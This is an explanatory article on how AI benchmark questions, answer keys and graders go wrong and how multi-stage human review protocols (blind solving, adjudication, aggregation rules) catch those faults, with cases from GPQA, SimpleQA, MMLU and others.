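# Multi-stage human verification of AI benchmark questions

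## What is a benchmark item, and what can be wrong with it?

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. It has a fixed set of problems and a scoring method, so people can compare how different models do on the same questions. Stanford HAI's *What are AI Benchmarks?* gives a similar definition. The score normally represents something broader than performance on those questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The task is to write a short answer to each problem, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

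Many people who rely on benchmark scores never read the questions. Developers use the scores to track progress from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores also inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that in 2024 the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of that framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A coding benchmark full of broken tasks could therefore have made a model look less risky than it was. Buyers read scores too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement by the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports.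 NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

Readers usually see a score averaged over hundreds or thousands of questions, which doesn't show whether any particular question is sound. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to inspect the questions by hand where they can.

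### The parts of an item

An item is one unit of a benchmark. It has at least a question, a reference answer (the answer the benchmark counts as correct, also called the answer key) and a grader, which decides whether a response is right. Many items also include a text or an image, and some include a worked solution that derives the reference answer step by step. The grader may be a line of code that compares two strings, a set of software tests, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Exact matching is the most common method. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of the scoring.

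The person who writes an item is its author. A reviewer checks an item that someone else wrote. An audit is a systematic check of a benchmark after its release, and most of the examples below come from audits.

In one such audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists went through six physics benchmarks. One item, from PHYBench, describes three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tying them together at the height of their centers and a fourth identical ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6·P/18, and the grader is a program that scores a formula by its "edit distance" from the reference. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, but the grader scored it zero. The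 fault was in the grader, since the question and the reference answer were both fine.

### Faults in the question

Wording is ambiguous when a competent reader can take it in more than one way. One item in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, asks for the lowest energy of a model magnet whose coupling constant J equals 1. Depending on the convention, J multiplies a product of either two Pauli operators or two spin operators, which are each half as large. The question did not specify which convention to use, though the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

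Sometimes a question leaves out information the solver needs. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and named the result MMLU-Redux. One econometrics question refers to "the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. That omission is easy to spot, but a reviewer trained in the US could miss the one in the law questions, which assume US law without saying so.

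A question can also rest on a false premise. An invented example is "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won only two, in 1903 and 1911. If the reference answer is 1911, the benchmark gives credit for that answer and marks a model wrong for pointing out the mistake.

A question may even contain its own correct answer. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which describes a cleaned-up Korean exam benchmark, lists these "leaked answers" among its error types.

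### Faults in the reference answer

The most obvious fault is a wrong reference answer. In RuleArena Tax, models work out a tax bill from written rules, and a program computes the reference answers. The instructions for one item are to subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the entry should be 0. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the program skipped the zero rule and carried −1,090 forward. This made the reference answer a refund of $387. With the rule applied and nothing else in the program changed, the answer is a bill of $703, so a model that followed the instructions got no credit. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Reference answers written by hand can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review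 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

Other items have several correct answers, but the key accepts only one. The key for an MMLU logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the brackets don't change the meaning. A Humanity's Last Exam question on metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. This question could equally be classed as missing information, since one added phrase could specify the number of cycles.

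A multiple-choice question can also have no correct option. Gema and colleagues suggest this can happen when someone cuts a five-option question down to four and drops the right answer. In MMLU's college chemistry questions, they found parsing errors that had turned part of the question into option A and removed the original option D.

### Texts and images that do not support the answer

When an item comes with a text, the reference answer may be true and still not follow from that text. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes items that pair a short extract from tax law with a statement to judge. For one of them, Xiao and Cai found that the full law supports the reference answer but the extract omits the table of tax rates. A model that answers correctly may have remembered the rates from elsewhere, or guessed. A model that fails may be perfectly able to apply a rule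 it can see. Xiao and Cai call such an answer *unsupported*, and they call a decision *underdetermined* when the material leaves the outcome open. In neither case does it follow that the opposite answer is right. (They picked the benchmarks and many of the cases deliberately, so their examples show what kinds of fault exist and not how common each kind is.)

Items with images can have two further problems. First, the question may be answerable without the image. An item meant to test vision tests general knowledge instead if it shows a photograph of the Colosseum and asks which city the Colosseum is in. Second, the image may contradict the reference answer. If a bar chart shows sales of 40 for 2019 and the reference answer is 45, a model that reads the chart correctly will be marked wrong.

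### Faults in the grader

LegalBench also has tax items with a numeric answer. Their grader extracts a whole number p from the response, compares it with the reference answer r, and accepts the response if

|p/(r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

which allows an error of roughly 10%. Before it extracts the number, though, it deletes every decimal point. With a reference answer of $259,487, a response of $259,487.13 turns into 25,948,713, about a hundred times too large, and the grader rejects it. There is a second defect in the formula. When the reference answer is zero, p would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number does. Four of the 96 items had a reference answer of zero, so no model could ever get them right.

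Some graders reject the benchmark's own correct reference solutions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that this happened on several tasks in GAIA2, a test for AI agents, because an auxiliary grading service ran under the wrong condition.

The opposite fault is a grader that accepts wrong answers. In an office task from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, an AI agent has to tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. When Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the budget verdict reversed, the grader gave full marks. OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that grades a model's changes to a program by running tests on them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

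Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so the average can hide them. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited its own benchmark of programming tasks, repaired the descriptions, solutions and tests, and then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them, with 87 going from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail. The net gain was only four passes, so the overall pass rate barely changed.

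### Why "good" or "bad" is too coarse a label

A correct answer can come from a faulty derivation. DeonticBench, another benchmark of legal rules, publishes programs that compute its reference answers. In one case, the taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob, and the law grants an exemption of $2,000 for the taxpayer and for each dependent, $4,000 in all. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but the total is still $4,000, so the final tax amount is correct. A reviewer who checks only the answer will approve this item, even though the same program would compute the wrong tax for a taxpayer with no dependents.

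An answer can also agree with its source but fail to answer the question. In one item from ConditionalQA, a benchmark for reading policy documents, the question is who *other than* a colleague or a union representative may go with a worker to a grievance meeting. The reference answer includes both. The policy does allow both to attend, so a reviewer who compared the answer only with the policy would see nothing wrong.

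*HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, labels each item's problem, answer and worked solution separately as valid, invalid or uncertain. Among the problematic items, most of the problem statements were valid, but only about half of the answers were fully valid, and more of the worked solutions were invalid than valid. A single "bad" label on those items would have led people to rewrite problem statements that mostly needed no change.

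The work needed to repair an item also depends on where the fault is. Of 56 PHYBench items on which GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to fail every attempt, Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 to the grader, which one better program could fix. Of 22 such items in UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they attributed 18 to the question or the reference answer, and those have to be fixed one at a time. Both counts cover only apparent failures, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmarks. Some faults involve two parts of an item. When a test requires something the instructions omit, the repairer can change either one. This may partly explain why the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI often gave one task several fault labels.

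No single check catches all of these faults. A reviewer who solves the question without seeing the key has a good chance of exposing a wrong key. But a tax lawyer who knows the rates by heart will solve the LegalBench item without noticing that its table is missing. To find that fault, the reviewer has to derive the answer from the extract alone. To find out whether an image matters, someone has to try the question without it. Reviewers looking for grader faults have to read models' responses as well as the questions and keys, as the Stanford AI Lab points out. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a tolerance that proves too strict only when the grader scores a correct output in a different order.

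### Reliability and validity

These faults can damage a benchmark's reliability or its validity. Reliability is the extent to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what people claim it measures. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) apply this distinction to the labels people attach to data, and note that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

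Grading that depends on random numbers makes a benchmark less reliable. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific coding benchmark, found grading of this kind, which meant the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Results can also vary between runs because models are inconsistent, which is not a fault in the items. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' results on any given question were steadier in the set about small tables of data than in the set about whether arguments are logically valid.

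Reference answers can be unreliable as well. In PolicyGuardBench, a model must judge whether an agent's recorded actions break a policy. In the stricter version of the test set, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of items, covering 143 of the 11,545 items, where the visible content within each group was identical but the reference answers conflicted. A model that always gives the same response to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those answers.

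A wrong key reduces validity but has little effect on reliability. The LegalBench grader will reject $259,487.13 every time, so rerunning the benchmark would never reveal the problem. Leaked answers, unsupported answers, unnecessary images and lenient graders also mainly reduce validity. Ambiguous questions and missing information can reduce both, because a model may choose one reading on its first attempt and another on its second, and its score then depends partly on luck.

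Validity can also fail when every item is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition that bars calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses its questions could have a perfect answer key and grader and still not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Checking items one by one will not find this kind of problem, because it lies in the choice of questions.

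## How is a multi-stage verification protocol put together?

Benchmark developers usually run several checks in sequence because different checks expose different faults. There is no standard sequence, and few projects use every step. A full protocol starts with training the reviewers and testing whether they can do the job. A reviewer then checks that the question is well-posed, meaning it has one determinable answer. Other reviewers solve it without seeing the reference answer (blind solving), and check that the text and image are enough to establish the answer and that the item needs the image. Someone compares their answers with the reference answer only after these checks, and another person settles any disagreement (adjudication). The item is then kept, revised, discarded or marked as uncertain.

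### One question from start to finish

In an invented benchmark item, a bar chart shows the annual sales of two bicycle shops, North and South, from 2019 to 2023. Its caption reads "Sales in hundreds of bicycles". North's bars are at 12 in 2021 and 18 in 2023, and South's are at 20 and 23. The author asks, "How much did sales grow from 2021 to 2023?" and gives 600 as the reference answer.

The reviewers first work through a practice batch in which the developers have planted some faults. Those who find enough of the faults can start on the real items.

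The first reviewer gets the chart, the caption and the question, but not the answer, 600. She can't tell which shop the question is about. North sold 600 more bicycles, South sold 300 more, and together they sold 900 more. "How much" could also mean a percentage. She rejects the item and writes down the possible readings. The author changes the question to "How many more bicycles did the North shop sell in 2023 than in 2021?", and a reviewer who never saw the old version passes it.

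Two more people answer the new question, one with 600 and the other with 6, and both note which bars they used. They also check that the figure supports the answer. The bars line up with the gridlines, so both values can be read from the chart, and the caption gives the unit. Another person tries the question without the chart and cannot answer it, so the question does need its image.

The second solver's answer of 6 doesn't match the reference answer, so the item goes to an adjudicator. She sees from the notes that the solver read the right bars but overlooked the caption, so she keeps the item. If both solvers had answered 6, she might have asked the author to print the unit on the axis. If there had been no caption and nobody had been able to trace the unit, she would have had to discard the item or mark it as uncertain.

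### Why the order matters

If the first reviewer had seen the answer, 600, at the start, she would probably have looked for a way to reach it, found North's bars and approved the original question. A reviewer who knows the answer can no longer judge blind whether the question is clear, so the clarity check and the blind solving have to come before anyone reveals it. A revised item needs a new reviewer for the same reason.

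Psychologists call the pull of a suggested answer the anchoring effect. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) looked for signs of it in people who labeled posts while seeing a model's suggestions. One group accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. The study concluded that the annotators stayed critical. The steady rates suggest that their trust didn't grow over time, but the suggestions could still have swayed them from the beginning. Hiding the answer during a clarity check takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible precaution even if the effect is small.

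Another way to keep the judgments separate is to give them to different people. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from the day's news, then asked two panels of four PhD students each to check samples. One panel judged only whether the questions were clear, and passed 92% of 200. The other compared answers with the source articles, 25 per person, and found no errors. A reviewer who only compared answers with articles could easily have approved the unclear questions.

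### A protocol with counts at each stage

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long online discussions, reports what happened to its items at each stage. Each item's author wrote the question, four options, the rule for choosing between them, and a list of the comments that support the answer. A different contributor saw only what a model would see, chose an option, and checked whether the discussion supported the author's answer. A third person reviewed the disagreements and any items that authors had flagged themselves.

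The second contributor chose the author's answer on 1,419 of the 1,553 candidate items. The third reviewer kept 43 of the other 134 and removed 91, and also reviewed and kept 24 flagged items on which the answers had matched. Of the 67 items kept after adjudication, 21 needed no change, and the reviewer asked for a clarification on 40 and a rewrite on six. Items that needed revision went through another round of blind solving. In a final check of 100 released items, the team found no wrong answers and two items that needed small changes in wording.

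Five graduate students from outside the project answered 150 of the released items and agreed with the reference answers 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.4% for the contributors on the candidate items. This gap makes the protocol look less reliable. The outsiders may have made more mistakes because the discussions are very long. But the same 20 contributors wrote and verified the items, so they may also have shared habits of interpretation that an outsider doesn't have.

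### Who should review

Authors are poor judges of their own questions because they know what they meant. *SciDocBench* (2026), a benchmark on scientific papers, has separate screens for writing and reviewing, and sends every item to someone who didn't write it.

Small teams can't always find enough outside annotators. For *TWIST* (2026), a test of memory in conversations, two people labeled 200 candidate items without seeing the reference answers, and one of them was the benchmark's author. The paper discloses this, and the other annotator was an outsider, which helps. Both independently marked 31 items as not self-contained. Of those, 26 came from two late batches the team had generated to fill a quota, so the labels exposed a problem with the batches as well as with individual items.

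Whether reviewers need to be experts depends on the item. Any careful adult can check the bicycle chart, but a question on quantum magnets needs a physicist. Readers can easily assume that reviewers are experts, so *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a scheme for rating how well datasets are documented, counts reviewers as non-experts if there is no information about them.

Experts need training too, because they know the subject but not the project's rules. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators judged AI-written mathematical solutions step by step. Most had advanced graduate-level education in mathematics, but the team still ran several pilot rounds with them and revised the instructions during them. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-study in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement between annotators.

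Practice rounds can show that the review form needs work. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), three undergraduates compared models' research ideas in pairs. After the undergraduates had practiced on eight cases, the organizers made the criteria more concrete and added a label for ties and invalid cases. The organizers also hid four control pairs among the 90 real ones. Because the organizers know what the result of a control item should be, these items can reveal a reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

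Klie and colleagues recommend screening crowdworkers with a test on sample tasks. A common shortcut is to admit anyone whose past work has a high acceptance rate, but they cite research that found no clear relation between such filters and quality. The test should include plenty of faulty items, because if 95% of the sample is sound, someone who approves everything will score 95%.

### Blind or informed, parallel or serial

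In informed review, the reviewer sees the reference answer and checks it. This is usually faster than solving from scratch. It can also suit answers with many parts, because a blind solver who overlooks one part of a long list produces a mismatch that doesn't expose any fault in the item. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, two annotators check each part of the answer and then look for missing parts, and they can consult five models' answers as they do so. However, informed review is more likely to let a plausible wrong answer through. *LongSocialBench* uses blind solving first and then informed review.

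Reviewers can also work in parallel or in series. Parallel reviewers judge the same version of an item independently, so disagreement between them can signal a problem. In a series, each reviewer works from the previous reviewer's version and can correct its errors, but may also repeat a misreading. *Hard2Verify* put its annotations through three rounds of review after the first pass, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

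*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, also used a series of checks. Forty-four people wrote the items, and a second person validated each item. The validators passed 39% without a flag, asked for minor corrections to 51% and discarded 10%. At least one more reviewer then checked each correction, since a correction can introduce a new error.

Developers also have to decide whether reviewers may answer "cannot tell". Reviewers who must choose between "sound" and "faulty" will guess when they are unsure, and nobody can later separate the guesses from the firm judgments. A "cannot tell" option avoids this, though tired reviewers may overuse it. To limit overuse, developers can require a written reason or send these items to an adjudicator. The adjudicator may still be unable to decide, and HLE-Verified has an "uncertain" label for such cases.

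### Turning several verdicts into one

When several people review an item, the developers need an aggregation rule to turn the reviewers' labels into one decision. The choice of rule can matter as much as the reviewers' skill.

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent. If any single flag removes an item, a faulty item stays in only when all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The rule therefore removes 93.6% of faulty items. It also removes 27.1% of sound items, because the probability that no reviewer flags a sound item is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules. Its last column assumes that 10% of the items were faulty to begin with.

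| What it takes to remove an item | Faulty items caught | Sound items removed | Faulty share of the items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag | 93.6% | 27.1% | 1.0% |
| Flags from a majority (two of three) | 64.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Flags from all three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

With 1,000 items, removing every item that any reviewer flags would discard about 338, of which 244 would be sound. That may be acceptable when there are items to spare, and OpenAI used a similar rule for SWE-bench Verified. It is wasteful when each item took an expert a day to write. It could also skew the benchmark toward easier questions if reviewers tend to flag hard ones because they can't follow them.

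*LongBench Pro* avoids much of this waste. It accepts an item if neither annotator finds a problem; otherwise, an expert makes the final judgment. In the example above, an expert would read 338 items instead of 1,000 and could restore the 244 sound ones.

All these figures assume that reviewers miss different things. Suppose a quarter of the faulty items have a fault that none of the three reviewers can see. For example, three reviewers trained in the US might all miss that MMLU's law questions assume US law without saying so. If each reviewer catches 80% of the other faulty items, each still catches 60% overall, as before, but the "any flag removes" rule now catches only 74.4% instead of 93.6%. The majority rule catches 67.2%, so the stricter rule loses most of its advantage. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot raise the figure above 75%. Adding a reviewer with a different background,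 or a different task such as answering without the image, could raise it further.

Majority voting also treats every reviewer as equally reliable. Statistical methods can estimate each person's reliability from the pattern of their labels and weight the votes accordingly, but Klie and colleagues found hardly any datasets that used them.

### Two small protocols

*VMMU*, by Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests, each stored as an image. Software cut most of them out of exam papers, so a crop could miss a line or a diagram. Three native speakers, all co-authors, checked the results with a tool that showed each cropped question beside the original document. They flagged bad crops, recorded the correct answer, and confirmed or rejected the software's classification of the question as needing its visual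 content.

*VMMU* accepted an answer only if all three reviewers agreed. Otherwise, they discussed it and went back to the source document. This is the opposite of the rule in the last row of the table, where all three have to agree to remove an item. A single dissent stops an answer, so the *VMMU* rule is as sensitive as "any flag removes", except that the dissent leads to a discussion. The reviewers are no longer independent during that discussion, and a confident one may persuade the others, but they can check the answer against the source document.

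The unanimity rule applied only to the answers, so the questions could still have other faults. For example, none of them were meant to be answerable from the text alone. Dang and colleagues later had a model and then people look for such questions, and found 185, about 7% of the benchmark.

*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,319 math problems from GSM8K into 5,343 AI-generated pictures. A problem about buying five crayons, for example, becomes a short series of scenes with a price list and a banknote. Seven annotators (five undergraduates and two doctoral students) trained for an hour, mainly on the types of error to look for. Two of them independently solved each problem and then labeled it "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Skip", with a written reason for either of the last two. They had to confirm that the pictures kept the original quantities and contained everything a solver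 needs. The team refined or regenerated any pictures that failed and rechecked them until they passed.

Having annotators solve each problem is a stronger check than having them look over the pictures. But the annotators also had the original wording, so they knew what the pictures were supposed to show. When Yuan and colleagues asked people to answer from the pictures alone, the participants got 91.15% right. Some of their errors will be careless mistakes, but others may come from pictures that make sense only to someone who has read the text.

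### How often developers do this

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Among the papers with human annotators, 41% reported a separate validation step, 22% a pilot study, 18% an entry test, 18% training for annotators and 9% control questions. Only one paper mentioned training experts. About 8% reported what Klie and colleagues call indirect validation, in which a later task has to reproduce an earlier result, as in blind solving.

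The review rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers, meaning that they reported nothing beyond, at most, combining several labels. The papers date from 2022 or earlier and cover training data as well as benchmarks. The review counted only what the papers mentioned. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) did the same for programming benchmarks, giving no credit for quality checks without explicit text about them. Some teams will have done more than they wrote down. However, Klie and colleagues expect their review to be too favorable, because they chose papers from leading conferences and mostly on popular datasets.

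Reporting is weakest on aggregation. Of the datasets that needed a way to combine labels, 34% used majority voting and 14% had someone settle the labels by hand, but 46% didn't explain their method clearly or at all. If the reviewers were like the three in the table, a reader of those papers couldn't tell whether the checks missed 6% of the faulty items or 78%.

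## How do reviewers check that the answer is right?

A reviewer can check a reference answer in three ways. She can solve the question blind and compare her answer with the reference answer. She can re-derive the answer from the question author's material, by opening the cited web page or redoing the calculation. Or she can read the reference answer and judge whether it is right, as in informed review. Blind solving is the most independent method, but it shows only whether the two answers match, and a mismatch may be the reviewer's own mistake.

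### What a match or a mismatch is worth

Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's reference answers are right, and that an expert who solves a question blind arrives at the reference answer 80% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. (The second figure isn't zero because experts sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author, or pick the same wrong option by luck.) Out of 1,000 questions, the expert will match 720 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so a match raises confidence in the reference answer from 90% to 720/730, or 98.6%. The expert will fail to match 180 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so after a mismatch the reference answer still has a 180/270, or 66.7%, chance of being right. The table adds a second expert who works independently.

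| Result of blind solving | Items out of 1,000 | Chance that the reference answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, match | 730 | 98.6% |
| One expert, mismatch | 270 | 66.7% |
| Two experts, both match | 577 | 99.8% |
| Two experts, one matches | 306 | 94.1% |
| Two experts, neither matches | 117 | 30.8% |

Deleting every item after one mismatch would discard 180 sound items to remove 90 faulty ones, so a mismatch should trigger adjudication instead. A second blind solver is a good way to begin, since an item with one match and one mismatch is more likely to be sound than it was before anyone checked it.

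As with flags from several reviewers, the second mismatch counts for this much only if the experts err independently. The table also doesn't account for which answers the experts gave. If the key has 24 and both experts get 42, the key is more likely to be wrong than if one gets 42 and the other 17, because people who solve a problem correctly get the same answer.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict a character's decisions, shows how many sound questions could be lost by deleting every question on which any reviewer disagrees with the reference answer. Three experts answered 176 of its questions without seeing the reference answers. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the options on those 19 and kept every question unchanged. The fourth expert knew the reference answers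 and may have been lenient, but deleting the 19 questions would have removed 11% of the sample, apparently without removing any flawed questions.

### SimpleQA and its revision

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. A paid annotator wrote each question and answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. The team also dropped questions that the second annotator thought had no single, lasting answer, and required sources from at least two websites. Trivia questions are easy to replace, so the team lost little by deleting them.

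A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grader had misjudged 15, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source the annotator cited. The remaining 28 exposed real faults. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

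Wei and colleagues estimated from this that about 3% of the questions are faulty. By the same numbers, half of the mismatches had causes other than a faulty question. The 3% is probably somewhat low, because the team investigated only the mismatches and would have missed any wrong answer that all three annotators took from the same mistaken web page.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) compared the reference answers for their 1,218 remaining questions with the pages the annotators had cited and with answers from several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and corrected others where they could. They removed another 44 because the sources didn't support the reference number to within 5%.

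That is 12% of the questions, four times the original estimate, but the two figures aren't comparable. Haas and colleagues had already cut the benchmark down, preferentially keeping questions that three leading models all got wrong. If a reference answer is wrong, correct responses are marked wrong, so this selection would tend to keep faulty questions. Conflicting sources are also a broader reason for removal than a wrong answer.

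Re-deriving the answers revealed problems that a matching answer can hide. Some of the cited links were dead or irrelevant, and one led to an NFT. Some reference dates were too precise for the question, and others were not precise enough. For many numeric questions, an exact figure was too strict, so the revised key gives a range. For example, the answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was originally 8,282, and now anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct.

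A reviewer who re-derives an answer from the author's source will repeat any errors in that source. Re-derivation works best when the answer comes from a procedure that someone can run again. The mathematicians who wrote questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a solution to each one, even though no model would see it. In several cases, they found a mistake this way and corrected the answer.

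MedCalc is a benchmark in which models compute clinical scores from patient notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an AI auditor that flagged 279 of the benchmark's 1,047 test answers as likely errors. Some of these answers were based on a value extracted wrongly from the note, and others on faulty logic for adding up the score. Physicians reviewed seven cases and agreed that all seven contained an error. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 65% of the flags were right, seven out of seven would still happen about one time in 20.

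### GPQA

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues built in 2023, has become the usual model for expert checking. Anyone can look up a date, but GPQA's questions are meant to be too hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

An expert wrote each question along with an explanation of the answer. Two other experts in the same field then tested whether the question had one correct answer. The first answered it, read the author's explanation, and gave feedback, which the author could use to revise the question. The second answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried the question with unrestricted access to the web, to test whether it was hard.

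Everyone had a financial reason to try. Question writers earned bonuses when experts got their question right and when non-experts got it wrong, which discouraged unclear or easy questions. Non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent more than half an hour on each question. Experts made almost $100 an hour on average. The rough time budget for each question was 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each non-expert attempt, or two hours in all. The whole benchmark cost about $120,000.

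On GPQA, experts chose the reference answer 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, when guessing would give 25%. One of GPQA's authors later said that he would expect up to about a third of the questions to contain mistakes. This follows from the experts' score, because if every mismatch came from a faulty question, 35% of the questions would be faulty. But the team read all the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those answers, about 9% of the total, as agreement raises the experts' score to 74% and lowers the possible share of faulty questions to 26%.

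Both figures apply to all the questions the team collected, before any filtering. They are also uncertain, because a match rate depends both on how many reference answers are right and on how often the experts err. Suppose again that experts match wrong answers 10% of the time. If they match right answers 80% of the time, an overall rate of 65% implies that 79% of the reference answers are right. If they match right answers only 70% of the time, the same 65% implies that 92% are right. Choosing between these estimates requires a separate measure of how often the experts err. The adjustment from 65% to 74% was an attempt to provide one, but it missed any mistakes the experts didn't notice, and some experts may have given in too easily after reading the author's explanation.

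Most people who cite GPQA scores mean the "diamond" subset of 198 questions. For a question to be included, either two experts had to answer it correctly, or one had to answer correctly and the other had to have made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. On its own, this last condition would favor faulty questions, because non-experts are also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The subset therefore depends heavily on the experts' answers matching the key.

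Even two experts can let a faulty question through. One GPQA question on quantum computing asks about the "Kraus operators" of a state, but channels have Kraus operators, not states. The first expert reported making a careless mistake, liked the question, and pointed out that a solver could find the answer by eliminating options. The second expert spotted the bad wording, but the only round of revision was already over, so it stayed in. One of the formulas also contained a mistake. If a blind solver can work out what the author must have meant, their answer will match the key and the fault will remain.

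GPQA's author estimated that between 74% and 100% of the diamond questions were sound, and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range. Later evidence supports that guess. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists review the diamond questions with worked solutions, and marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the original authors. For several of these, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt. The specialists saw a solution while judging each question, so they may have missed some faults.

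A few doubtful questions now matter when comparing the best models. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which Vals AI has stopped updating with new models, the top three scores in September 2026 ranged from 94.70% to 95.45%, a difference of one or two questions.

### Does seeing the answer sway reviewers?

The specialists in the last example judged an answer they were shown. Most large annotation projects now use some version of this method, often with an answer that a model proposed. Experiments on the method mostly involve labeling text or reading tables rather than checking benchmark answer keys, but the reviewer's task is similar.

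*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each quotation. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and a control group saw none. In the main set of 200 quotations, a majority of labelers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them.

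GPT-4's suggestions didn't make anyone faster, but they did make the model look more accurate. Its accuracy score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A benchmark developer who has people approve a model's proposed answers, and then tests the same model, could inflate its score in the same way.

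Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than the tension in a rope, though, so a person may reasonably accept a suggested label they wouldn't have thought of. The experiment also had no independent record of the correct labels, so it shows that suggestions changed people's answers but not that the answers got worse.

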